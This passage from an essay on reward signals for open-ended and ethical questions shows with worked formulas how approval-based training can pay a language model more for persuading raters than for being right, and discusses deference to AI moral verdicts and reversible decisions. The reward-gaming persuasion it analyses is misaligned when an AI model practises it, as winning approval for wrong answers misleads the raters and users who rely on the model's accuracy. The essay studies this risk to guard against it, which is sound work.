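Game programs could improve on their teachers because a winning move earned a reward even if every expert disliked it. Developers can train language models similarly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. For open-ended tasks, according to *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), they often use another language model to score answers against written criteria. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that the method used for checkable tasks does not simply extend to those where nobody can check quality directly.

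In ethics, the reward would have to come from approval, whether people give it or a model predicts it. The average reward is *s*θ + α(1 − θ), the same formula as for a score against imperfect labels. Here θ is again the share of the model's answers that are right, *s* is the chance that raters approve of a right answer, and α is the chance that they approve of a wrong one. Improving accuracy by one percentage point raises the average reward by *s* − α percentage points.

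Suppose that raters approve of 60% of the model's right answers (*s*) and 30% of its wrong ones (α), and that the model is right 60% of the time. Its average reward is 48%. If it becomes right 80% of the time, the reward rises to 54%. If it instead learns to argue so persuasively that raters approve of 75% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, the reward rises to 73%, although the model is no more accurate than before. Raising its accuracy to 80% would then add only one percentage point. Training would therefore reward persuasiveness much more than accuracy.

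Where most raters share a mistake, α is larger than *s*, and becoming more accurate lowers a model's reward. If developers trained Models A and B until they always gave the answer that most people approve of, both would be right about 900 of the 1,000 questions. Both scores would rise from 90% to 100%, even though Model B had become more accurate and Model A less accurate.

Approval is still useful when raters can follow the reasons for an answer and check the facts, because *s* is then well above α. A model trained on approval may even become better than its raters, as in weak-to-strong generalization, if their mistakes are scattered. The danger is greatest on questions that people find hard to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make a related argument about using AI agents for safety research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Where human judgment is systematically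 flawed, they expect the agents' work to contain undetected systematic errors, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

### Deferring, looking again and keeping decisions reversible

People will have to decide how to respond when a capable model gives a moral verdict that surprises them. Suppose that considered opinion is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions like the one in dispute, and that the model's errors are independent of ours. If the model is right 95% of the time, the chance that it is right when it disagrees with us is

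(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 68%.

If the model is right only 80% of the time, the chance is 31%. Someone who thinks these two accuracies are equally likely should put the chance at 44%. A person who knew the model's accuracy would know whether to defer, but nobody can measure that accuracy without a ground truth.

A 44% chance of being wrong is still a very good reason to look again. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that an AI's output should be one reason among others and should not replace a person's own judgment. The paper is about how much weight to give an AI that people already recognize as an authority. People do not yet recognize AI as an authority in ethics, so the case for treating its verdicts as one reason among others is even stronger there.

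Reviewers can start a second look by checking the facts behind the verdict and any contradiction the model claims to have found in the common view. Because a persuasive model may be wrong, they should also hear the best case for the opposite answer, perhaps from another model. They should not dismiss a verdict just because it seems strange, since Model A's best answers would seem as strange as Model B's worst ones. In a Forethought podcast, Bentham's Bulldog and the interviewer Fin Moorhouse discuss the risk that rejecting weird-looking moral conclusions will lock in something mediocre.

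If people do act on a verdict, they can try to keep the decision reversible. Carlsmith argues that societies often get philosophical questions wrong, sometimes with serious harm, but that the worst mistakes are the ones that send us permanently in the wrong direction. Dai would not give anyone, human or AI, the power to end the slow process by which people correct their moral views. One commenter on Dai's essay suggests starting with changes that almost nobody considers wrong, such as ending poverty.

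The value of being able to reverse a decision depends on how well people can judge it later. Suppose a policy has a 70% chance of being right and would last 100 years. Each year it does one unit of good if it is right and one unit of harm if it is wrong. On average, adopting it permanently yields 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 units. Now suppose people review the policy after 10 years, judge it correctly 80% of the time, and abandon it if they think it is wrong. The average rises to 49 units. If the review is no better than tossing a coin, the average falls to 22, because people are as likely to abandon a good policy as a bad one.

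Keeping a decision open is therefore useful only if people also protect what might improve their later judgment, such as accurate records, free discussion and a voice for those the policy affects. Even then, living under a policy may change the standards people use to judge it.

Waiting can also do harm that nobody can undo. Benjamin Lay published his book against slavery 21 years before the Philadelphia Quakers began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. The people whom members enslaved could not get those years back, even though the Quakers could have changed their rule at any time.
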